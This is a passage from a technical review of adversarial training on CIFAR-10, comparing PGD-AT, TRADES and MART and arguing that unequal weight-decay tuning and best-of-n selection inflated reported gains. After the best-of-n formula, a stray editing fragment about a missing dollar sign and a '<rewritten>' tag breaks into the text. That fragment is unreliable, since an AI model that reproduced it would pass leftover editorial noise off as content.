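Early stopping cannot fully explain why PGD-AT caught up with TRADES, because TRADES had stopped early too. Pang and colleagues noticed this, and also that the PGD-AT network that Rice and colleagues trained was more robust than the 2017 network even without early stopping. After the full 200 epochs, its robust accuracy was 48.6%, against 45.8% for the 2017 network under similar PGD attacks.

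Comparing the code turned up two differences. TRADES used a weight decay of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and kept batch normalisation in eval mode while crafting its training attacks. Rice and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and train mode for PGD-AT. In their conference slides, Pang and colleagues set out the weight decays behind three comparisons that seem to contradict one another:

| Comparison | TRADES weight decay | PGD-AT weight decay | Better method |
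|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | TRADES |
| Rice and colleagues | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | PGD-AT |
| Gowal and colleagues | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | TRADES |

They conclude that nobody was wrong. This is slightly too favorable to the first comparison, where the stopping times also differed, but it explains how PGD-AT could win in one paper and lose in the next.

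### Weight decay

To measure the effect of each setting, Pang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 and no extra data. Their default recipe, which mostly follows Rice and colleagues, is PGD-AT with batches of 128, an initial learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, train-mode batch normalisation, and gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each weight update over into the next. Training lasts 110 epochs with learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 105, so the overfitting that usually follows the first cut has only ten epochs to develop. They kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. In most experiments they changed only one setting, using a ResNet-18, a WRN-34-10 or both.

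Weight decay mattered more than any other setting on which published methods commonly differed.

| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WRN-34-10 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WRN-34-10 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20 | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
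| WRN-34-20 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| WRN-34-20 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

On the WRN-34-10, raising weight decay from the lowest value to the highest adds 5.8 points under AutoAttack and changes clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. (The abstract's figure of more than 7% is for PGD-10.) Doubling the network's width at the highest weight decay adds only 1.1 points. Although authors took care to match architectures, a WRN-34-10 with a weight decay of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ beats a network twice as wide with $2 \times 10^{-4}$ by more than three points.

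Anyone who chose the weight decay by clean accuracy would have had no reason to prefer $5 \times 10^{-4}$. The three values also gave similar results in ordinary training, without attacks. Rice and colleagues had tested weight decay as a remedy for overfitting and found little benefit, but they started from $5 \times 10^{-4}$, the best of the three common values, and increased it in factors of ten, so they never tested the two worse ones.

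### The other settings

The next table shows what happens to the WRN-34-10 when one setting departs from the default.

| Change | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 86.09% | 57.31% | 53.00% |
| Softplus activation | 86.60% | 56.44% | 52.70% |
| Learning rate rises over 10 epochs | 86.35% | 56.31% | 51.96% |
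| Eval-mode batch normalisation | 87.38% | 56.04% | 51.93% |
| Perturbation limit rises over 10 epochs | 86.66% | 56.25% | 51.88% |
| Weaker training attack at first | 88.29% | 56.06% | 50.19% |
| Adam optimiser | 81.00% | 52.54% | 46.52% |
| Batch of 512, learning rate scaled up in proportion (0.4) | 86.47% | 55.49% | |
| Batch of 512, learning rate still 0.1 | 86.29% | 50.17% | |

(Pang and colleagues give no AutoAttack scores for the batch-size runs.)

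Most of these effects are small, and Pang and colleagues report a single figure for each configuration. They repeated runs only for a retuned TRADES network. Across five random seeds, its AutoAttack score had a standard deviation of 0.10 points at a limit of 8/255 and 0.24 points at 0.031. If PGD-AT varies about as much, gaps of 0.2 or 0.3 points in the table could easily be noise.

Batch size has little effect as long as the learning rate grows in proportion to it. Without that scaling, accuracy under PGD-10 falls by 6.4 points with a batch of 512 and by 3.7 points with a batch of 256. Four of the 21 methods in the survey of settings combined a batch of 256 with a learning rate of 0.1, although their schedules differed from the one used in this test. On their code page, Pang and colleagues rate batch size as insignificant, which seems right only when the learning rate is scaled with it.

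They give the choice of optimiser the same rating. Variants of gradient descent with momentum do score within about half a point of each other, but Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, loses 5.7 points. The experiment used only one learning rate for Adam, 0.0001, so some of that loss may come from poor tuning.

Moderate label smoothing probably helps a little, but it needs more care because it can mask gradients. On the WRN-34-10, the PGD-10 score rises up to 0.4, the strongest smoothing tested, but the AutoAttack score peaks at 0.2. Pang and colleagues also attacked their ResNet-18 with 1,000 PGD steps and ten restarts, using a loss based on the gap between class scores. Its robust accuracy was 50.55% without smoothing, 50.90% with smoothing of 0.2, and 50.44% with smoothing of 0.4.

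The benefit of a smoother activation function depends on the network. ReLU, the usual choice, sets negative inputs to zero, and Softplus is a smooth version of it. Replacing ReLU with Softplus adds about 1.4 points under AutoAttack to a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, but only 0.1 points to a WRN-34-10 trained the same way in eval mode. Weight decay can also affect a comparison of activation functions. Four other functions did much worse at the default weight decay, so Pang and colleagues used a tenth of that value for them.

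Eval-mode batch normalisation raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on all six architectures tested. The AutoAttack score changed by at most 0.34 points in either direction.

Weakening the training attack, unlike the other changes, had been published as an improvement. Friendly adversarial training, a method from 2020, stops the attack on each training image soon after the network gets that image wrong, and allows extra steps later in training. Pang and colleagues tried three schedules for the extra steps on the WRN-34-10. Clean accuracy rose by 2.2 to 2.7 points, while accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.1 points under PGD-10 and by 2.0 to 2.8 points under AutoAttack, so PGD-10 misses much of the loss in robustness. Some users might still want this trade-off, and the method's own released network scores a respectable 53.51%.

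### Two methods at two weight decays

How much can one setting distort a comparison? Pang and colleagues trained both PGD-AT and TRADES at the two disputed weight decays, using a WRN-34-10, a limit of 8/255 and train-mode batch normalisation. Their AutoAttack scores allow four different comparisons:

| | PGD-AT at $2 \times 10^{-4}$: 48.72% | PGD-AT at $5 \times 10^{-4}$: 52.19% |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES at $2 \times 10^{-4}$: 50.94% | TRADES leads by 2.2 | PGD-AT leads by 1.3 |
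| TRADES at $5 \times 10^{-4}$: 53.83% | TRADES leads by 5.1 | TRADES leads by 1.6 |

At equal weight decay, TRADES leads PGD-AT by about two points. Tuning weight decay only for TRADES more than doubles that lead. Tuning it only for PGD-AT puts PGD-AT ahead, because the better value adds 3.5 points to PGD-AT, more than TRADES's lead at the old value. The WRN-34-20 shows the same pattern. TRADES leads by 2.2 or 1.0 points at equal weight decay, depending on the value, leads by 5.2 if only TRADES is tuned, and trails by 2.1 if only PGD-AT is tuned.

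Rice and colleagues probably found PGD-AT ahead of TRADES because the two methods had different weight decays. They used $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for PGD-AT and $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for TRADES, and PGD-AT led by 1.8 points under an attack similar to PGD-10. In these runs, the same weight decays give PGD-AT a lead of 2.0 points under PGD-10, but TRADES leads by 0.8 points when both methods use $5 \times 10^{-4}$.

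The example also separates the sources of PGD-AT's own recovery. The original 2017 network scores 44.04% under AutoAttack. Keeping the old weight decay but using the 110-epoch schedule and the best checkpoint gives 48.72%, and changing the weight decay brings it to 52.19%. Roughly 4.7 points come from stopping time and other differences between the two implementations, and 3.5 points come from weight decay.

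The two-point lead does not isolate the effect of the TRADES loss. TRADES has lower clean accuracy in these runs, by 1.6 points at the smaller weight decay and 2.0 points at the larger, so part of the lead may come from trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy.

### Why weight decay matters

Pang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is overfitting. With a small weight decay, the network learns faster at first, but its robust accuracy on test images also starts to fall sooner. If overfitting were the only cause, cutting the learning rate earlier should fix the problem. They moved the cuts to epochs 40 and 45 for the two smaller weight decays, just before overfitting set in. Clean accuracy then matched that of the $5 \times 10^{-4}$ network, but robust accuracy was still lower.

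They also suggest that weight decay widens the margin between images and the decision boundary. They plotted slices of the input space around individual images, with one axis along a PGD perturbation and the other in a random direction. With weight decay of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, the region of correct predictions is larger. An image with a thin margin still counts as correct on the clean test, which would explain why clean accuracy barely changes. However, a handful of plots is only an illustration, and saying that the margin is wider is close to saying that the network is more robust.

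Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, approach the question through the weights instead of the images. They measure how much the loss under attack rises when the trained weights $w$ move by a small random amount $\nu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w+\nu,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big] - \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

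A small value means that the network is in a flat region of the loss. The loss surface for test images differs slightly from the one for training images, and in a flat region this difference raises the loss only a little. In each layer, the size of $\nu$ is at most a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights. Without this limit, weight decay could change the measurement simply by making the weights smaller.

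Stutz and colleagues found that, across many CIFAR-10 networks, flatter solutions tended to be more robust, and larger weight decay was associated with both flatness and robustness. This is a correlation, so flatness may not cause the improvement. They also found that weight decay reduces robust overfitting but doesn't remove it, which is consistent with even well-tuned runs needing early stopping.

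In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) searched a grid of weight decay values for PGD-AT on a WRN-28-10. Small values led to robust overfitting. Large ones prevented it but kept the network from fitting even the training images. The best value on CIFAR-10 was $8.9 \times 10^{-4}$, above the $5 \times 10^{-4}$ that Pang and colleagues recommend.

### Retuning TRADES and the faster methods

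Pang and colleagues write that the larger weight decay improves TRADES by about 4 points under AutoAttack and about 1 point in clean accuracy. Their full results show a gain that varies with the network, the batch-normalisation mode and the perturbation limit:

| Network | Mode | Limit | AutoAttack at $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | AutoAttack at $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | train | 8/255 | 50.94% | 53.83% | 2.9 |
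| WRN-34-10 | eval | 8/255 | 51.54% | 53.80% | 2.3 |
| WRN-34-20 | train | 8/255 | 51.18% | 54.22% | 3.0 |
| WRN-34-20 | eval | 8/255 | 50.59% | 54.39% | 3.8 |
| WRN-34-10 | train | 0.031 | 51.52% | 53.51% | 2.0 |
| WRN-34-10 | eval | 0.031 | 51.85% | 54.64% | 2.8 |

Only the WRN-34-20 in eval mode gains close to 4 points, and the average gain is 2.8. The retuned version's five-run average of 54.28% is only 1.2 points above the network that Zhang and colleagues released, which scores 53.08% at a limit of 0.031. The rerun with the released network's weight decay and mode reached only 51.85%. It may have done worse because it trained for longer. According to the code page, the retuned TRADES networks used the 110-epoch schedule, whereas the original stopped at epoch 76.

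Even so, the retuned TRADES networks ranked first among the AutoAttack results that Pang and colleagues list for training without extra data. At 8/255 the WRN-34-20 scored 54.39%, ahead of a 2020 method of their own at 53.74% and friendly adversarial training at 53.51%. TRADES, a 2019 method, had thus overtaken later methods with a new weight decay and schedule. Some of those later methods might also gain from retuning, since friendly adversarial training also used a weight decay of $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

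The larger weight decay also helped two methods that need less compute, though by less. Fast adversarial training rose from 42.99% to 44.06% under AutoAttack. Free adversarial training, which saves time by reusing gradient computations, rose from 44.24% to 45.66%. Both used a WRN-34-10 and short schedules of 15 and 24 epochs. The gains may be smaller because a short run leaves less time for overfitting and for weight decay to act.

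### How widely the results apply

All of these experiments use CIFAR-10, and Pang and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not carry over to other datasets. The best weight decay for PGD-AT does change with the dataset. Ghiasi and colleagues ran grid searches and found that it was $5 \times 10^{-4}$ on CIFAR-100, $2.1 \times 10^{-3}$ on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes) and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ on SVHN. The SVHN runs used a smaller network, but that seems unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference. Copying the CIFAR-10 value to a new dataset could produce another undertuned baseline.

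Pang and colleagues do not specify which images they used to pick the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy, but they probably used the test set. They adapted their code from Rice, Wong and Kolter's code for *robust overfitting* (2020), which saves the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test images unless the user sets an option to use held-out images. The training command that Pang and colleagues published does not set that option. Choosing the checkpoint on test images should raise every score slightly, but Rice and colleagues put the effect at about 0.2 points in their own check, far too little to explain the weight-decay results. The effect matters more for label smoothing, where the gain is under a point and Pang and colleagues also chose the best of several strengths by test score.

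Tuning weight decay alone does not guarantee a strong baseline either. With the best fixed value from their search, Ghiasi and colleagues got 45.19% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, seven points below the PGD-AT network of Pang and colleagues, which also used a fixed weight decay. The method Ghiasi and colleagues proposed adjusts weight decay throughout training to keep its effect on the weights in proportion to that of the loss. It reached 50.03%, 4.8 points above their tuned baseline but still about two points below the network of Pang and colleagues. The two setups differ in network depth, learning-rate schedule, number of attack steps and amount of training data, any of which might contribute to the gap.

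Researchers have not settled on one recipe since. In some experiments, *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) follows the 110-epoch schedule with a weight decay of $5 \times 10^{-4}$. In others, it uses 200 epochs to match the methods it compares against. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), which studies how to choose a subset of the training images, still trains TRADES with a weight decay of $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

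## 2020 to 2021: what TRADES and other changes add to a strong baseline

Pang and colleagues found that, at equal weight decay, TRADES scored one to two points higher than PGD-AT under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind posted a broader study in the same month, October 2020. They trained more than 150 networks, mostly changing one part of adversarial training at a time, and also found TRADES ahead by about one point. Several changes that keep the same loss function improved PGD-AT by about as much.

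### A baseline trained ten times

Most of these experiments use a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The baseline is PGD-AT, trained for 200 epochs with batches of 128, a weight decay of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and a 10-step attack. During training, Gowal and colleagues measured accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack on 1,024 held-out images and kept the best checkpoint. They trained each configuration twice and ran the final test only on the network with the better held-out score.

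That test combines AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, with five restarts each, and MultiTargeted, a PGD attack that targets particular wrong classes. Its results are close to AutoAttack's, with 53.38% against 53.42% on the network that Rice and colleagues released.

Over ten training runs, the baseline's robust accuracy averaged 50.80%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. A second baseline, which also trains on 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, averaged 58.41% with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. A gap of 0.2 points between two methods could therefore be noise, but a gap of a full point is unlikely to be. The comparison slightly favours the alternatives, because each alternative's score is from the better of two runs while the baseline's is an average. With this much variation, that adds at most about 0.13 points on average.

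### TRADES and MART

The study compares PGD-AT with TRADES and with MART (misclassification aware adversarial training), another method that had reported better results. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Zou, Wang and colleagues noted that an adversarial example is defined only for an image the network already classifies correctly, so they asked what misclassified images contribute to training. According to *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), they took a network with 87% training accuracy and selected the 13% of images it misclassified. Leaving those images unperturbed during training drastically reduced robustness, while leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unperturbed had little effect.

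MART gives the misclassified images more weight. If $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, $y$ is the true label and $x'$ is the perturbed image, the loss is

$$L_{\text{MART}} = -\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\, \big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x),\, p(x')\big)$$

The first term is the PGD-AT loss, and the second penalizes confidence in the strongest wrong class. The last term resembles the TRADES penalty, but it is multiplied by one minus the probability that the network gives the true class on the clean image. This factor is 0.05 when that probability is 95% and 0.8 when it is 20%.

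| Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, extra data | Robust accuracy, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

TRADES improves robust accuracy over PGD-AT by 1.1 points without extra data and 1.0 points with it. Both gains are more than four times the baseline's standard deviation. However, TRADES lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points without extra data and 2.6 points with it. Without extra data, MART matches the robust accuracy of TRADES but loses twice as much clean accuracy. With extra data, its robust accuracy is slightly below that of PGD-AT.

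MART can look much better than this under a weak attack. The large MART network, a WRN-70-16 trained with extra data, fell from 71.08% to 60.63% accuracy when the attack got stronger. The best TRADES network of the same size, which also had other improvements, lost only 1.3 points between 40-step PGD and the stronger attacks. It ended at 65.87%, above the MART network, although PGD alone would have ranked it lower.

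*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* found the same problem in a retest that trained MART and PGD-AT on a WRN-34-10 with the same schedule and weight decay. MART led by 2.5 points under PGD-20 (58.56% versus 56.10%) but trailed by 1.5 under AutoAttack (51.10% versus 52.60%). The retest also used SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. SPSA was 5.3 points weaker than PGD-20 against PGD-AT but almost as strong as PGD-20 against MART, as one would expect if MART partly masks its gradients.

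MART gains about a point of robust accuracy in one study and loses one and a half in the other. Gowal and colleagues saw a larger drop in clean accuracy, possibly in exchange for more robustness. Neither result suggests that MART reliably improves on a well-trained PGD-AT network.

### Ordinary changes to PGD-AT

The next table shows what happens to the baseline without extra data when one thing changes. The TRADES row is there for comparison.

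| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.85% | 50.80% | |
| Weight averaging ($\tau = 0.999$) | 84.62% | 52.21% | +1.41 |
| TRADES loss | 82.74% | 51.91% | +1.11 |
| Training limit of 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | +1.01 |
| Batch of 512, learning rate 0.2 | 83.31% | 51.68% | +0.88 |
| Turning a fifth of the images grey | 84.29% | 51.49% | +0.69 |
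| Swish/SiLU activation | 85.60% | 51.40% | +0.60 |
| 16-step training attack | 85.90% | 51.31% | +0.51 |
| 100 epochs instead of 200 | 84.30% | 49.89% | −0.91 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | 83.90% | 47.49% | −3.31 |

(For Swish, a smooth activation function also called SiLU, the text of the paper gives a gain of 0.8 points, but the detailed results give 0.6.)

Some of the smaller gains may be partly luck, since several rows show the best of a handful of values. Still, the baseline clearly had room for improvement, and a less careful choice of schedule would have weakened it by three times as much as TRADES improves it.

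Weight averaging is the most useful of these changes because it hardly reduces clean accuracy. With $\tau = 0.999$, the evaluated network averages the weights over roughly the last 1,000 updates, or two and a half epochs. Values from 0.995 to 0.999 added 1.3 to 1.5 points, while values of 0.975 and below added nothing. With extra data, 0.995 worked best, adding 0.73 points, while 0.999 lost 1.25 points. The extra-data run uses larger batches and a quarter as many updates, so the same $\tau$ averages over a much larger part of the run, which may explain the loss.

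Averaging also makes early stopping less likely to miss the best checkpoint, because the averaged network stays near its peak for about 25 epochs. This could account for some of the gain, but probably not all of it. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that snapshots from one training run have the same overall robust accuracy but differ on which images they get right. Combining such snapshots improves robust accuracy, and averaging their weights approximates this with a single network.

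Gowal and colleagues tested three data augmentation schemes popular in ordinary training, and all three lowered robust accuracy, by 0.4 to 3.4 points. But in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that augmentation helps when combined with weight averaging. When they also used generated images, they reached 64.20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

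Training with a perturbation limit above the 8/255 used for testing can be expected to raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. With a training limit of 9.6/255, PGD-AT comes within 0.1 points of TRADES in robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is 0.9 points higher. Gowal and colleagues conclude from this that PGD-AT can close the gap with TRADES.

That comparison retunes only PGD-AT. An appendix shows that TRADES also benefits from a larger limit when there is no extra data, although the main text says that it does not benefit similarly. At 8.8/255, its robust accuracy rises to 52.80%, with no loss of clean accuracy. When each method uses its better limit, TRADES leads by 1.0 points, almost as much as before. With extra data, a larger limit only hurts TRADES, and its lead shrinks to 0.7 points.

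### Why Rice and colleagues found PGD-AT ahead

Rice and colleagues reported PGD-AT 1.8 points ahead of TRADES, while Gowal and colleagues reported it 1.1 points behind, leaving a 2.9-point difference to explain.

Attack strength explains some of this. Gowal and colleagues also tested their networks with 40-step PGD, using a loss based on the gap between class scores. Under that attack, the two methods nearly tie without extra data, at 53.87% for PGD-AT and 53.85% for TRADES, and PGD-AT leads by 0.35 points with extra data. Under the stronger attacks, TRADES leads in both cases, a shift of 1.1 to 1.4 points in its favor. The shift is 1.4 points for the released networks that Croce and Hein tested and 0.8 points for the networks of Pang and colleagues. A shift of this size would shrink the lead that Rice and colleagues reported for PGD-AT to between 0.4 and 1.0 points.

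(Weak attacks can also err in the other direction. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES training sometimes produces networks that look more robust than they are, and compares this with the failure of logit pairing. A comparison under PGD could therefore favour either method, depending on the run.)

Checkpoint selection explains very little of the difference between the two methods, because Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose checkpoints for both. They also trained TRADES on both the short schedule from its paper and the 200-epoch schedule, and the longer one gave a slightly better best checkpoint.

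The unequal weight decays matter more. When Pang and colleagues used the larger weight decay for both methods, TRADES improved by 2.8 points relative to PGD-AT under PGD-10. This change and the stronger attack are together more than enough to explain the disagreement.

One result from Gowal and colleagues complicates this explanation. They varied the weight decay of PGD-AT too, and it made hardly any difference within the usual range:

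| Weight decay | Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 50.72% | 46.43% |
| $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 50.80% | 52.19% |

Both groups kept the learning rate at 0.1 until epoch 100, so the schedule is not an obvious cause, and a six-layer difference in depth seems unlikely to matter this much. The two programs may apply weight decay differently. The larger effect is probably the better one to use in explaining the result of Rice and colleagues, because Pang and colleagues adapted their code from that study. But a baseline with a small weight decay is not necessarily five points too low.

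Competent implementations of the same baseline also differ by about as much as the gap in dispute. For PGD-AT on a WRN-34-10 with a weight decay of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, Gowal and colleagues report 51.18%, Pang and colleagues report 52.19%, and *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports 52.60%, a range of 1.4 points.

Comparing two methods' scores from different sources therefore can't establish a one-point difference between them. The weight perturbation paper seems to make such a comparison for TRADES. The AutoAttack score it reports for TRADES, 53.08%, is identical to the leaderboard score of the network released in 2019, and its scores for two other methods also match leaderboard entries exactly. The 0.5-point lead it reports for TRADES over PGD-AT is therefore probably based on an old TRADES network and a new PGD-AT network.

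Even within one group's experiments, a baseline may be slightly weak. On a WRN-34-20, the PGD-AT network of Gowal and colleagues scores 52.91%, 0.5 points below the released network of Rice and colleagues under the same attacks. With extra data, Gowal and colleagues' TRADES network almost exactly matches an earlier published one, at 59.45% against 59.47%. If their PGD-AT score is half a point too low, the lead of TRADES would be closer to half a point than a full point. Run-to-run variation and Rice and colleagues' use of test images to choose a checkpoint could also explain the 0.5-point gap.

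### How large the TRADES advantage is

Comparisons within a single study are the most informative. The table below lists those that use a weight decay of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for both methods and a strong attack.

| Comparison | PGD-AT | TRADES | TRADES lead | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 50.80% | 51.91% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Same, better training limit for each | 51.81% | 52.80% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
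| Same, extra data, limit of 8/255 | 58.41% | 59.45% | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-10, train mode | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Same, eval mode | 51.93% | 53.80% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-20, train mode | 53.26% | 54.22% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Same, eval mode | 53.14% | 54.39% | 1.3 | 1.2 |

TRADES leads the baseline in every comparison by one to two points, down from a reported lead of more than nine in 2019. Rice and colleagues were therefore right that most of the original gain did not come from the loss function, but some advantage does remain under a strong attack, as Gowal and colleagues reported.

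It is harder to say how much of the remainder is a real improvement. In most rows, TRADES loses at least as much clean accuracy as it gains in robust accuracy, and PGD-AT can make a similar trade with a larger training limit. The comparison that uses the better limit for each method is the most favourable to TRADES, because the robust gain is larger than the clean loss. But clean accuracy in the PGD-AT baseline varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so a 0.7-point difference in clean accuracy means little.

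### Combining the parts

Gowal and colleagues then combined the useful changes: TRADES, weight averaging, Swish and a larger network. The larger network, the WRN-70-16, has 267 million parameters, compared with 36 million for the WRN-28-10. They also used batches of 512 when training without extra data. When training with extra data, they took 70% of each batch from the extra images instead of half. The next table compares the results with the best earlier AutoAttack scores they list.

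| | Best earlier score | Combined, same network size | Combined, WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra data | 53.74% (WRN-34-20) | 56.86% | 57.20% |
| With extra data | 59.53% (WRN-28-10) | 62.80% | 65.88% |

Without extra data, 3.1 points of the 3.5-point gain remain at equal network size, so the larger network adds very little. With extra data, 3.3 points of the 6.4-point gain remain, and the rest comes with the larger network. Clean accuracy at equal size barely changes, rising by 0.5 points without extra data and falling by 0.2 with it.

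The earlier score with extra data came from a network trained with TRADES, so switching to TRADES can't explain the improvement over it. Better use of the extra data probably explains a good part of the improvement. In separate PGD-AT experiments, reselecting and relabelling the extra images with a different classifier added 0.7 points, and drawing 70% of each batch from them added 0.95.

With the changes combined and no extra data, WRN-34-20 scores 56.82% under the study's own attacks, 3.9 points above plain PGD-AT on the same network. Tested separately on the smaller network, TRADES added 1.1 points, weight averaging at the value used here added 1.3, the larger batch added 0.9 and Swish added 0.6, which also total 3.9. The match is partly a coincidence, since the networks differ and Pang and colleagues found that such gains do not simply add up. As a rough estimate, though, the TRADES loss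 accounts for a little over a quarter of the improvement.

The same settings also worked on other datasets, although most of those comparisons also change the network. On CIFAR-100, the combined method reached 30.03% without extra data using a WRN-70-16, while the earlier 18.95% came from a ResNet-18. SVHN allows a fairer test, because Gowal and colleagues trained their own early-stopped PGD-AT baseline on a WRN-28-10. With the same network size, their combined method raised robust accuracy from 50.08% to 56.83%. Under 40-step PGD the gain was only 2.4 points, so testing with that weaker attack alone would have missed most of the improvement. The baseline may also be undertuned, since Ghiasi and colleagues found that PGD-AT works best with a much smaller weight decay on SVHN than on CIFAR-10.

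## How unequal tuning produces an apparent improvement

With better settings for PGD-AT, most of the early gains shrank to one or two points. A gap of that size can appear between two equally good methods when researchers try more settings for one than for the other.

### The best of several tries

Suppose researchers train a method with $n$ different configurations and report the best score. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected best score is

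$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + c_n s, \qquad c_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

` block above is missing a `$` after `\Phi(z)`, so this is the corrected version:

<rewritten>
Here $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the area under it to the left of $z$. The integral includes every case in which one of the $n$ scores lands at $z$ and the other $n-1$ fall below it.

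| Configurations tried ($n$) | Expected lead of the best over the average ($c_n s$) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56$s$ |
| 5 | 1.16$s$ |
| 10 | 1.54$s$ |
| 20 | 1.87$s$ |
| 50 | 2.25$s$ |

Suppose two identical methods have scores that average 50% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and researchers run the baseline once but report the best of 20 runs for the new method. The expected scores are 50% for the baseline and 51.87% for the new method, an apparent improvement of nearly 1.9 points. Each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the new method beats the baseline 20 times out of 21 on average.

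The baseline's first few tries reduce the expected gap most. Five tries would reduce it to 0.7 points, and ten would reduce it to 0.3. The new method would still win 80% of the comparisons when the baseline gets five tries and 67% when it gets ten, but usually by a smaller margin.

A standard deviation of 1 point is not extreme for adversarial training, since one change of weight decay moved the PGD-AT score of Pang and colleagues by 3.5 points. Real scores are rarely normal, though. They tend to have a ceiling and a long tail of bad configurations. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, a paper on language processing, give a formula that works for any distribution of scores $V$:

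$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\,\big(P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\big)$$

The bracket is the probability that the best of $n$ scores is exactly $v$. Researchers can estimate it from their tuning trials, without extra training. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased downward, and they derived an unbiased one.

### Better settings and lucky runs

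A configuration can come out on top because its settings are better or because it was lucky with its random seed and the test images. If these two sources of variation are independent, their variances add up to the total: $s^2 = s_{\text{settings}}^2 + s_{\text{luck}}^2$. For normal scores, the expected lead of the best configuration splits in the same proportion:

$$c_n s = c_n\frac{s_{\text{settings}}^2}{s} + c_n\frac{s_{\text{luck}}^2}{s}$$

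The settings part remains when someone retrains the network with a new seed and tests it on fresh images. The luck part vanishes.

Gowal and colleagues' ten baseline runs had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, which is a rough estimate of the variation due to luck. If the total standard deviation is 1 point, luck contributes only 0.10 of the 1.87 points in the example. The other 1.77 points come from settings that really make the network more robust. They are not evidence for the new method, because the same search would have found equally good settings for the baseline.

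If the 20 tries differed only in their random seed, the lead would be due entirely to luck and would be only 0.43 points. Lucky selection can therefore explain reported gains of a few tenths of a point, but not gains of several points.

The usual precautions don't correct for a baseline that had fewer tries. Choosing the configuration on held-out images removes most of the luck from the reported test score, and repeating the final run with several seeds shows how much luck remains. But a paper could do both and still report most of the 1.77 points as an improvement.

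### How the search decides the winner

When two methods really differ, the number of configurations tried can determine which looks better. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple classifier, with a convolutional neural network on sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. They ran 50 random configurations of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten configurations, and the neural network did for larger ones. Each ranking is correct for its range of budgets, so a claim that one method is better is incomplete without the budget.

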